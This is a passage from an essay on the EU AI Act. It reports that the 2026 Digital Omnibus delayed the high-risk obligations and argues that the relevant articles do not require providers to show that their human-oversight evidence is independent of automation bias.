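Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says it delays most of the high-risk obligations. Most of these rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such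 as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A tax chatbot for consumers may not count as high-risk.

Even once the two articles apply, they won't require providers to show that their evidence is independent. They don't mention blind judgements, planted errors or withheld outputs, or address whether the people giving feedback learned the subject from the provider's system. A provider could use any of these methods to comply, and the delayed standards could still include some of them as recommendations. But a provider could also train its overseers to be wary of automation bias, collect thousands of approvals from dependent users, and never find out how many errors those users had accepted.
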